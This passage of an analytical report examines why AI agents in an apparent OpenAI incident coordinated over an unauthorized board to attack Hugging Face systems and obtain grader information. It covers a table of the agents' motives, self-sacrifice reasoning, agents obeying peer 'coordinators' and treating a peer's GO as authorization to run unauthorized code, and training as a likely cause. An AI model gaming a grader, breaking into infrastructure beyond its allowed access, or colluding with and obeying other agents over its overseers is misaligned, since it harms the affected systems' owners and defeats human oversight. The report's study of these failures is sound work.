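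Neither OpenAI nor the investigators report evidence that the agents were scored relative to one another. Each agent had its own task, and one agent's pass did not hurt another's result. In Stein's model, this is the case where θ, the contested share of the business, is zero, so an agent gives up no lead by telling a rival about an idea. DeepMind's agents, by contrast, were racing one another for credit.

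Information could still lose value when too many agents used it. One agent considered keeping a method to itself until it had finished, because someone might block the method if many others used it too. Such caution seems to have been rare.

The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons 100 agents had for joining the attack on Hugging Face during the busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

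| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning favors | 21 |

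Nearly all of these agents wanted something that might help them pass. At least 18 of the 21 that mentioned helping also wanted information about the grader, so few if any joined out of generosity alone. But the investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and the counts cover the attack, not the riskier experiments.

A shared goal doesn't by itself give a selfish agent a reason to work toward it. If 700 agents are searching for something that will help them all, each could leave the search to the other 699 and concentrate on its own task. Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding, although agents did prefer work that would also help with their own tasks. Explicit trades of favors were rare. The impossible tasks may partly explain the lack of free-riding, since an agent that cannot make progress alone gains nothing by saving its effort.

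Many volunteers for the riskier experiments also had little left to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that were almost out of budget, and reminded poisoned ones that their flags were worthless. An agent with no chance of passing risks nothing by volunteering, so it needs only a very weak reason to do so. Suppose an experiment would end an agent's own chances but raise those of 300 others by one percentage point each, or three extra passes in total. An agent with a 2% chance of passing would volunteer if it valued another's pass at 1% of its own, while an agent with a 50% chance would have to value it at about 17%.

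Agent 49903, which first proposed sending back information about the grading, behaved as this calculation suggests. It planned an ambitious experiment of its own but was over 90% sure that it already had the right flag. It estimated that the experiment could help in fewer than 5% of cases and might carry a risk of more than 20%, and it removed its preparations minutes before submitting. This is only one agent, but it withdrew when it had something to lose, even though it had thought of the idea and understood its value to the others.

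The volunteers often had more to lose than they thought. An agent called EARLY[big] had a very large budget left and hesitated to end its run. Other agents urged it on, and it decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It believed this because it was poisoned, but it could have passed by submitting the flag it had seen. Because the agents shared this mistake about the grader, they thought a volunteer gave up almost nothing, when it could be giving up a near-certain pass. The investigators could not determine how EARLY[big]'s experiment went.

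Some agents seem to have helped because another agent told them to. One, KAM1196A, had promised to risk its task, and reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to delay the experiment by two hours, but a recruiter pressed it to keep its word, and it appears to have given in. OpenAI describes another agent that stopped because it doubted it should run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. A peer then posted GO with a six-minute deadline, and the agent treated this as authorization and continued.

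Obedience explains these cases better than it explains the incident as a whole. Only 25 of the 100 agents in the table mentioned an assignment or a division of labor. Agents also ignored holds and vetoed one another's plans, and a few left the board because they considered the hacking unethical. KAM1196A also had mixed reasons, mentioning fairness and the value of the result to many others. An experimenter could measure obedience separately by sending agents the same risky request either as a coordinator's order or as a newcomer's suggestion.

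Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, which probably made communication easier. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand messages that seemed too short to make sense, and suggest that similar models with similar tasks shared much of the context. Being copies might also have led the agents to treat one another's success as their own, but there is less evidence that it made them generous. In the reasoning that the investigators quote, agents refer to "peers" and "the collective", and use "exact duplicate" to mean an agent with the same task. No agent argues there that it should help others because they run on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined a board where most of the others ran on a different model. And in Yadav and colleagues' experiment, copies of o3 withheld information from one another even though they were instructed to cooperate.

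OpenAI attributes the behavior to training. It trains its models to delegate work and exchange messages on shared tasks, using a tool it provides. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised a channel. An agent would leave a note for its own later use, another would find it, and both would realize they could work together. Training then reinforced this behavior. Over one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

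Habit could explain why the agents cared about the others at all, which the calculations of gain and loss leave out. When agents train on a shared task, helping a teammate usually helps the team succeed, so an agent can do well by helping without working out what it will get back. An agent with this habit might also help strangers with separate tasks. Wijk and colleagues saw agents take up a line of work on the board with little thought about whether it would benefit them. Habit would also fit the wiki case, where agents with a different kind of task began pooling answers at about the same time.

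Training on shared tasks seems the most plausible source of the agents' willingness to help, but the evidence is indirect. OpenAI found that improvised communication became more serious during training, but it did not find that training on shared tasks was the cause. A direct test would compare two models that differed only in whether they had received that training, and OpenAI has not reported one. It is now training models to distrust unauthorized instructions from other agents and to stop when a task is impossible. If a later model still shares information freely but refuses risky assignments, that would suggest that obedience and the habit of helping are separate.

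The habit also didn't determine what every agent did, since some agents running on the same model walked away or, like 49903, put their own tasks first. The models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI did not report whether the models also became less willing to help one another.
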